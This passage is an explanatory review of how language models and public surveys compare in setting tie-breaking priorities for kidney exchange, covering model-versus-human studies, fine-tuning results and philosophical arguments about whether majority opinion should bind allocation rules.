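Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked all eight profiles in the same order as people. The two DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient almost regardless of drinking and health, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the lighter drinker almost regardless of age and health. The win rates imply that DeepSeek-R1 chose the younger patient in about 96% of the pairs that differed in age, compared with 84% for people. Llama 3.3 chose the lighter drinker in about 95% of the pairs that differed in drinking, compared with 78% for people.

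The researchers contrast this rigidity with people's more flexible judgements, but the human figures are averages over 289 respondents, which can look flexible even if each respondent is rigid. The average would be the same if 84% of respondents always chose the younger patient and 16% always chose the older one. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed did decide hard cases by a single characteristic.

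### Contested cases and coin tosses

The third test used clear and controversial cases from Boerstler and colleagues' study of changing answers. In the clear cases, where more than 90% of people typically chose the same patient, the models chose that patient too. In several controversial cases, most models chose the patient most people had rejected. They tended not to let child dependents or lighter drinking make up for a record of serious crimes. They also gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

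The models would have been a poor substitute for a survey on the controversial cases, which are the main reason an exchange needs one. Their agreement with people on the clear cases is weak evidence in their favor, since almost any sensible rule gets those cases right. Differing from the majority on a controversial case is not a serious fault in itself, because an answer chosen by 45% of people is still a common one.

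The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when given the option, although people with the same option chose it for 30% of their answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still far less than people did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference overall. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair without seeing its earlier answers, however, it always tossed a coin for two pairs that differed only in drinking, the kind of case that people often prefer to leave to chance.

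### Newer models and past behaviour

Three of the four researchers ran a further study on 12 models, eight of them released in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4. They tested seven of these both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 versions. The cases came from the experiment on responsibility in which one of two patients used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs but has stopped, and both have the same prospects.

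In that experiment, 67.6% of people's choices went to the patient who had never behaved that way. The models decided at random 82.6% of the time. They rated the other patient as somewhat less responsible for the behaviour than people did (5.38 on a seven-point scale, against 5.95), mainly because they gave lower ratings when the patient could not easily have known the risk. They also rated deciding on that basis as more unfair (5.6 on the same scale, against 3.9 for people). Versions with extended reasoning chose the patient with no such history 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for the other models.

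This seems to contradict the earlier finding that models rarely toss a coin. Hosseini and colleagues explain that the earlier patients differed in age, health or dependents, which gave the models an accepted reason to choose, whereas these patients differed only in blame. Five models still picked the third option 73.5% of the time when it read "flip a coin", so the wording was not responsible. However, Llama 3.3 is the only model in both studies, so newer models may also be more willing to randomise. The format also had an effect, as random choices fell from 83% to 64% when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation.

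Models also favoured equal treatment in other tests. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models put justice ahead of the other main principles of medical ethics and most often took it to mean equal shares.

A language model that has to choose between patients may rely on details that should not matter. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, gave a GPT-5 chat model 30,618 choices between patients competing for help such as a faster appointment. They told it that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, and gave it no option to choose at random. It chose the patient listed first 76.6% of the time. After adjusting for position, they estimated that it would choose an Indigenous patient over an otherwise identical White patient 81% of the time, and a high-status professional over an hourly service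 worker only 31% of the time. A kidney exchange could avoid these particular effects by leaving out race and occupation and showing every pair in both orders.

### Training a model on people's answers

An exchange could also survey people first and then train a model on their answers. The researchers behind *Who Gets the Kidney?* tried this with four smaller models whose internal numbers anyone can download and adjust. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original numbers and learns a small correction to them. If $W$ is one of the model's large tables of numbers, training replaces it with

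$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only 32 columns and $A$ only 32 rows. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000, the method learns 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

The data came from 132 people who each judged 40 random pairs. The researchers trained the models on the first 30 answers from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten. They then repeated this with answers from people who could also choose to toss a coin. The table shows how often each model predicted the answer correctly.

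| Model | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | Coin allowed, before | Coin allowed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

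Before training, the models did little better than guessing on forced choices. Training improved all four, but the best only matched a decision tree with at most four yes-or-no questions about each pair. A committee could read that tree on a single page. For cases described by three numbers, a language model costs more to use and is no more accurate.

Training did not teach the models when people are undecided. None of the four tossed a coin before training and all did afterwards, but more than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice. They also failed to toss a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. If people tossed coins about 30% of the time, as in the earlier survey, about 70% of randomly placed coin tosses would be in cases where the person had made a choice, so the models may have been only slightly better than chance. The training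 data described the two patients but not the person judging them, and people differ in how readily they decline to choose, so the models had little information for predicting coin tosses.

Showing a model one person's earlier answers did not solve this. The researchers gave eight of the original models 20 answers from one person as examples and asked them to predict that person's other 20. For forced choices, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 57.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, from 58.5% to 64.2%. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 answers reached 82.4%, so the examples contained enough information for more accurate predictions.

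### One model compared with many people

Most of these tests compare many answers from one model with single answers from many people. This can seem unfair, because a person who judged the same pair 60 times would mostly repeat themselves and so vary less than a group would. It might be better to compare a model's answers with one person's repeated answers, which changed 6 to 20% of the time in the five-session study by Keswani and colleagues. The models would probably still look more consistent, though that study used different cases.

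Dickerson, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce reply that they are not treating a model as a population. They ask whether its answers come in the same proportions as people's because, in practice, one system would answer the same kinds of question repeatedly. This reply is convincing for a service that advises thousands of users, but less so for an exchange that wants a fixed order of priority. Freedman and colleagues' tie-breaking rule also favours the same profile every time, although its scores come from a human survey. An exchange with a fixed order needs the model to rank the profiles correctly, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did and Llama 3.3 did not.

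Repetition causes problems if a model replaces survey respondents. Sixty answers from one model do not count as sixty separate opinions, so Hosseini and colleagues base their main statistical claims on averages for each model version. Priority scores would also be hard to estimate, because a Bradley-Terry model gives no finite score to a profile that never loses. For eight of the nine older models, the young, healthy light drinker won 100% of comparisons, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

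*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 25 American doctors on 50 medical dilemmas. The doctors were often divided, and in 24 of the dilemmas no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Each model answered every dilemma ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the dilemmas. Its answers varied no more when the doctors were divided than when they agreed. Yet eight of the models had overall priorities within the range that covered 95% of individual doctors, measured by distance from the doctors' pooled priorities. Each of these models therefore resembled a single doctor with firm views. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask another, but a hospital system that relied on one model would apply the same priorities to everyone.

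Pooling answers from several models matches human judgments slightly better than using one model. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared the share of people who found a person's behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did, across 1,618 everyday dilemmas. The best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and a pool of models by 22. Where people were most evenly split, the gaps grew to about 34 points for the single models and 30 for the pool. They grew partly because a model that always gives the same answer to a dilemma is 50 points off when people split evenly on it.

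Adding randomness can also bring a model's moral choices closer to people's. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2026) did this with dropout, which switches off random parts of a model while it answers. But to know how much randomness to add for a new case, an exchange would first have to find out how divided people were about it.

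## Whether public opinion should set the weights

A survey or a trained model can predict which patients most people would put first, but an exchange still has to decide whether to follow public opinion. Public judgements could matter as evidence of which priorities are right, or because people are entitled to a say in a system they pay for and may depend on, whether or not their views are right. If people seem to be mistaken, someone who treats their answers as evidence will want to correct those answers, while someone who thinks the public has a right to decide may see the correction as overruling the public.

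### The case for asking the public

An exchange has to choose weights, since equal weights are also a choice. Freedman and colleagues complain that the formula behind the weights is often ad hoc and opaque. This complaint applies less to the American point table, because OPTN publishes the points and explained many of them when it proposed them.

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make a broader case against relying on professionals alone. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. after a donor died in a car crash and had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He had no time to read their charts, and he presumably liked some of them more than others. Hospital ethics committees have more time, but rarely enough to review everything, and their members may listen to some colleagues more than others or fall into groupthink.

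These are good reasons to settle priorities in advance, but exchanges already do that, and the subcommittee behind the American table spent more than two years on it, so it can't be called hasty. The stronger objection to letting experts set the weights is that their values may differ from everyone else's, and medical training doesn't make those values correct. In the British survey of patients and professionals, for example, professionals gave each year of a patient's age three times the weight that patients did.

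Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that the public has some right to have its values represented because it pays for public hospitals, and that a hospital that ignores those values may lose support. But paying for hospitals is a reason to survey taxpayers, while being affected by the allocation is a reason to survey patients and donors. These groups can disagree, so an exchange has to decide whose opinion to use before it surveys anyone.

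The other main argument, which Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer discuss in *Moral AI* (2024), starts from disagreement among moral theories. A programmer who picks one theory imposes it on everyone who rejects it, and even a single theory's rules can conflict, since a surgeon with one kidney may owe it to each of two patients. The argument doesn't by itself support a survey, though, because "follow the majority" is also a moral principle that many people reject.

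Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg appeal to ideal observer theory, which holds that we are justified in believing an act is wrong if and only if an informed, rational and impartial observer would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. A utilitarian and a defender of patients' rights can both accept this, because the theory doesn't specify the observer's reasons. Survey respondents fall short of this ideal, but their answers may still be evidence of what such an observer would think.

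Freedman and colleagues similarly connect their survey to the idea that a vote can estimate an underlying truth. The classic argument for that idea comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose each of $n$ people, where $n$ is odd, independently has a chance $p$ of judging correctly. The chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

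If each of 101 people independently has probability $p = 0.6$ of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. If a common prejudice lowers $p$ to 0.4, that chance falls to about 2%. Asking more people helps only if the typical person is more likely to be right than wrong, and we can't tell from the survey answers whether that is so.

### What a preference can justify

Some philosophers doubt that the results of the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, have any moral authority. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) argues against the whole project of discovering "public morality" and programming cars to match it. Dumouchel (2019), in *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines*, argues that the experiment has very little to do with ethics and amounts to a market survey of whether people will accept a dangerous technology. A survey result describes what people chose,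 but concluding that anyone ought to act on it requires a further premise.

Health economists face the same gap when they use surveys to decide which treatments public insurance should cover. Boerstler and colleagues cite Rogowski and John (2024), who question the moral basis of this practice and argue that common ways of combining preferences may not produce equitable or socially valuable results. One difficulty is that "preference" can mean several things. A person without children might gain more from free exercise classes than from a clinic for sick children, but still think it fairer to fund the clinic. If a survey adds up what people want for themselves, it may produce a rule that few of them would call fair.

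Kidney surveys mostly avoid the problem of self-interest, because respondents say who should get the kidney and have nothing to gain from the answer. But averaging their judgements of fairness can produce an order of priority that no respondent holds. If a fair rule is one that everyone could agree to, the average judgement matters less than whether the patients who lose under the rule have reason to accept it.

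*Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the Moral Machine's creators, gives public opinion a "modest yet valuable" role, smaller than their critics suggest. It rejects turning survey answers directly into policy. Officials can instead use the answers to anticipate how people will react, or to choose when experts can't agree. A German commission on self-driving cars, for instance, recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. This is a reasonable defence of running surveys, but not of copying a kidney exchange's weights from one.

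### A single choice and a standing rule

Even wise respondents could give bad guidance if they are asked the wrong question. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, objects that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." Someone who imagines a single crash may think a car should hit an elderly person rather than a baby. If every car followed that rule, supermarket car parks would become too dangerous for elderly people to go shopping.

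The objection applies directly to kidney exchange. A respondent who gives one kidney to the lighter drinker sees the other patient lose once. An exchange applies that answer in every match run, so a type O patient with a low score can lose one tie after another. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg partly anticipate this by noting that some versions of ideal observer theory apply to social norms instead of single acts, and that these versions are the ones relevant to hospital policies. Yet they ask people about pairs of patients. Surveys in which people compare the results of whole policies come closer to what Jaques wants, provided respondents see how often the same patients lose.

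Jaques also argues that thinking about rules makes it easier to see options that a forced choice leaves out. A city can add crossings and guardrails so that the dilemma arises less often, and chance may be the fairest way to settle the cases that remain. A kidney exchange could likewise recruit more type O donors and draw lots when plans tie.

### Prejudice and missing context

Moral Machine visitors tended to spare people who were fit or had high social status. Jaques blames the format as well as the visitors. If respondents must choose between two people described only as a doctor and a homeless person, they can base their choice only on those labels, and the question implies that the labels matter.

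*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) describes experiments by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray that tested the effect of forcing a choice. Participants decided how to program self-driving cars, and some could choose to treat young and old people equally.

| How participants could answer | Save the young | Treat both equally |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 96.1% | – |
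| Equality option, first wording | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| Equality option, second wording | 38.8% | 61.1% |

The first wording did not mention killing, so some participants may have thought that nobody would die. With the second wording, most still chose equality between young and old, but 81.6% wanted cars to save more lives rather than fewer. People seem much more willing to give up ranking individuals than to give up saving as many as possible. This supports putting the number of transplants first in a kidney exchange and being cautious about using personal characteristics.

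The Moral Machine team replied with data from 585,531 visitors who could use sliders to correct the priorities implied by their choices. More than 99% moved at least one slider, but the strong preferences remained, including the one for saving the young. Paulo and colleagues suspect that some visitors did not want to contradict their earlier answers. They also point out that treating people equally could mean ignoring their characteristics or choosing at random, and participants may have disagreed about which it meant. The coin-toss option in the kidney surveys is clearer because it specifies how to make the decision.

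The usual reply to worries about prejudice is to leave certain characteristics out. In a preliminary survey by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's team, the vast majority agreed that a patient's chances should not depend on race, religion, gender, wealth, politics, sexual orientation or use of government assistance. Researchers who remove these are applying people's own standards. But this method removes only the prejudices that people recognise. Most respondents in the same survey thought that smoking and the abuse of alcohol or drugs should affect a patient's chances, even if the behaviour came before diagnosis. If hostility to drinkers is a prejudice, a majority that shares it will choose to keep drinking as a criterion.

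### Respondents' knowledge and interests

Survey respondents usually know little about medicine. Some may penalise drinking because they assume it often causes kidney failure, although doctors advising the British survey said it rarely does. A short briefing could correct that belief.

A harder problem is that respondents lose nothing if their answers are bad. Asking only people with something to lose, such as patients, would create the opposite problem, because they have an interest in rules that favour them. In *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999) found that 13% of smokers in a York study wanted to give heavy drinkers lower priority for health care, compared with 44% of non-smokers. Smokers may have understood better how hard such habits are to break, or they may have been protecting people like themselves.

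The difference also shows how much the result depends on who votes. At those rates, support for ranking drinkers lower would be 38% in a group where one person in five smokes and about 29% in a group where half do. Freedman and colleagues want all the stakeholders to help set real weights, but say the best mix is unclear. Giving stakeholders different shares of the vote, as the Pittsburgh food charity did, assumes that someone can justify the shares.

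### Correcting what people say

Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell (2019), in *From public preferences to ethical policy*, would let public preferences influence policy on self-driving cars only after screening for bias, and only to the degree that they match major ethical theories. The second condition is hard to apply when the theories disagree, and that disagreement was one reason for asking the public. If support from one theory is enough, a penalty for drinking would pass because luck egalitarianism supports it. If every theory has to agree, hardly any contested preference will pass.

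Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg go further and try to predict what people would think if they were better informed. They take the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. For kidneys, researchers would give respondents different amounts of information and measure how their choices change. They could also look for confusion by describing patients by three, six or nine characteristics. A respondent who relies heavily on one characteristic only when there are nine may be confused. A model could then predict how each person would judge without ignorance or confusion. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this "artificial improved democracy", but acknowledge that they have not tested all of these methods.

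Suppose 60% of uninformed respondents want to rank heavy drinkers lower, but only 45% of those who read a medical briefing do. The improved model would drop the penalty, even though nobody in the first group changed their mind. This is progress if the answers are evidence and the briefing is accurate and balanced. But if people have a right to decide, the exchange has replaced their votes with a prediction.

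Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that the corrections rely on standards people already accept, since nearly everyone criticises judgements based on ignorance or bias. This is convincing when the mistake is a false belief about kidney disease, but less so when researchers must decide whether a reaction is a distortion or a moral view. Someone who gives a characteristic more weight when it appears in a longer description may be confused or may be responding sensibly to context, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the two are hard to tell apart.

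They also propose correcting indirect bias by comparing the chances of, say, Black and white patients who are otherwise alike. Like the American waiting-time credit, this requires data on race. Researchers must also know which other differences between patients justify unequal chances.

### Discussion before the vote

Researchers can give people time to reflect instead of predicting what they would think after reflection. Dolan and colleagues put 60 patients from two general practices in York into ten groups, which each met twice, two weeks apart. They answered a questionnaire at the start of the first meeting and parts of it again at the end of the second. At first, about half wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs, but many of them no longer did after the discussions.

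The second questionnaire asked again about 21 characteristics that might raise or lower a patient's priority. In 105 cases a participant moved from favouring or penalising a characteristic to giving everyone the same priority, and in 17 cases a participant moved the other way. Random changes of mind would not be so lopsided if people's views had stayed the same overall. But no comparison group answered twice without discussion, so the study can't separate the effect of discussion from that of having two weeks to think.

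Participants became less willing to penalise heavy drinkers, but their support for the principle behind the penalty held steady or grew slightly. The share who wanted lower priority for people largely responsible for their own illness was 28% before the discussions and 35% after. Perhaps discussing actual habits made them doubt that drinkers and smokers were fully responsible. An exchange that asked only about the principle would have missed the change in attitudes to heavy drinkers.

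People still favour some patients over others after discussing the question. In *A note on a discussion group study of public preferences*, Dolan and Shaw asked 23 people in York, over two meetings, who should get donor kidneys. The groups wanted priority for patients who would do badly without a transplant, younger patients and those with dependants. They thought waiting time mattered too, but less.

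Relying on deliberation assumes that discussion improves people's judgement rather than just making them more polite or more willing to agree with a confident speaker. Dolan and colleagues found no sign that particular groups had pushed their members in one direction. Their participants also became less keen on giving the public more influence over priorities, and more sympathetic to health managers. Someone who trusts deliberation therefore has to take seriously the participants' doubts about how much influence the public should have.

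An exchange could combine the two methods by having a panel of patients, staff and members of the public propose weights, then surveying the population to see whether most people would accept them. The panel would hear objections from minorities whose views are hidden when survey answers are averaged. If a few members had dominated the panel, the survey would provide a check on its proposal.

### Who answers for the weights

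A score of 0.103 for young heavy drinkers doesn't show who decided that they should come third. Patients can ask a committee for its reasons, and a government can replace the committee's members, but survey respondents are anonymous and never agreed to govern real transplants. Officials could defend an unpopular ranking as the public's choice, much as UNOS has argued that hospitals, not its own policy, determined how to calculate kidney scores.

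The best reply is that officials remain responsible, because they choose the questions, the characteristics, the respondents and the way of combining the answers. That responsibility helps a patient only if a named board adopts the weights, publishes its reasons and reviews the results. "The Moral Machine Experiment" argues that officials who dismiss the public's view should be ready to explain why. The German commission, for example, rejected all discrimination by age, although most Moral Machine visitors wanted to spare the young. Officials who follow the public should have to explain their choice too, because telling a patient who loses out that most people agreed gives them no reason to think the rule is fair.

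Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would keep a doctor in charge. Their system would learn from a surgeon's earlier judgements and ask the surgeon to reconsider when a choice differs from its prediction. This is a sensible safeguard when a surgeon must decide at 3 a.m. who gets a single kidney, but it suits an exchange less well, because no surgeon can compare all the possible sets of transplants.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose making public opinion one formal input to policy. Policymakers using CREP look for a position that reconciles public attitudes, people's behaviour and competing ethical principles, and they give attitudes much more weight where reasonable people disagree. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*,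 compare CREP with a referendum on personal responsibility for health. A referendum gives everyone a direct vote, but its result is coarse and leaves out their reasons. A vote to rank drinkers lower would not show whether voters were worried about relapse or wanted to assign blame. CREP can take those reasons into account, but someone has to judge which disagreements are reasonable, and that gives much of the power back to experts.

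### Should a majority's view of heavy drinkers bind an exchange?

Suppose an exchange uses priorities only to break ties, and two tied plans differ only in their last patient. Before diagnosis, one patient had one drink a month and the other had five a day. Both have now stopped. In Freedman and colleagues' survey, respondents chose the lighter drinker in about 78% of the pairs that differed in drinking. The exchange has to choose the lighter drinker too only if the majority has authority over the question, the majority may hold past drinking against a patient, and the survey measured what people really want.

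The last of these premises is the easiest to challenge. The survey forced people to choose, and many people prefer a coin toss when that is an option. In York, support for ranking heavy drinkers lower fell to less than half after discussion, even among non-smokers. That study was small and concerned health care in general, so a larger study about kidneys might have different results.

Ties have to be broken somehow, and a penalty that applies only to ties never reduces the number of transplants in that match run. But a lottery wouldn't reduce it either, and would give both patients a chance. Under the penalty, the drinker loses the tie and may not get another match. The exchange therefore needs a reason to prefer the penalty to a lottery, and people base that reason on different premises.

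| Premise | Should the exchange rank the heavy drinker lower in ties? |
|---|---|
| The public may settle any lawful question about the exchange by majority | Yes, if the survey measured its view properly |
| The public may settle such questions after informed discussion | No, on the York evidence |
| Public judgements are evidence of what is right | Only if most people are likely to be right about drinking |
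| A transplant does less good if the patient is likely to drink again | Yes for patients likely to relapse, whatever the majority thinks |
| People who knowingly risked their health have a weaker claim | Yes if hospitals can tell who knew the risk, whatever the majority thinks |
| Past conduct never weakens a patient's claim | No, however large the majority |

Two of the arguments for penalizing past heavy drinking do not depend on public opinion. A board that accepts either one should say so openly and write a narrower rule than a penalty for all past heavy drinkers, which would also affect patients who are unlikely to relapse or did not know the risk.

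Jaques's discussion of jaywalking supports the last row. Jaques argues that a car programmed to avoid only pedestrians who cross legally would in effect impose the death penalty for jaywalking, and people do not deserve to die for small wrongs. Even if choosing between two patients does not punish either of them, with a lottery neither patient's past would count against them.

The case for binding the exchange is weak, because it relies on a forced choice that many people would rather not make and some abandon after discussion. A lottery is the better default for this tie. Age could be different, since the York groups that discussed kidneys still favoured younger patients at the end. Someone who defers to considered public judgement could therefore let age, but not drinking, break a tie.
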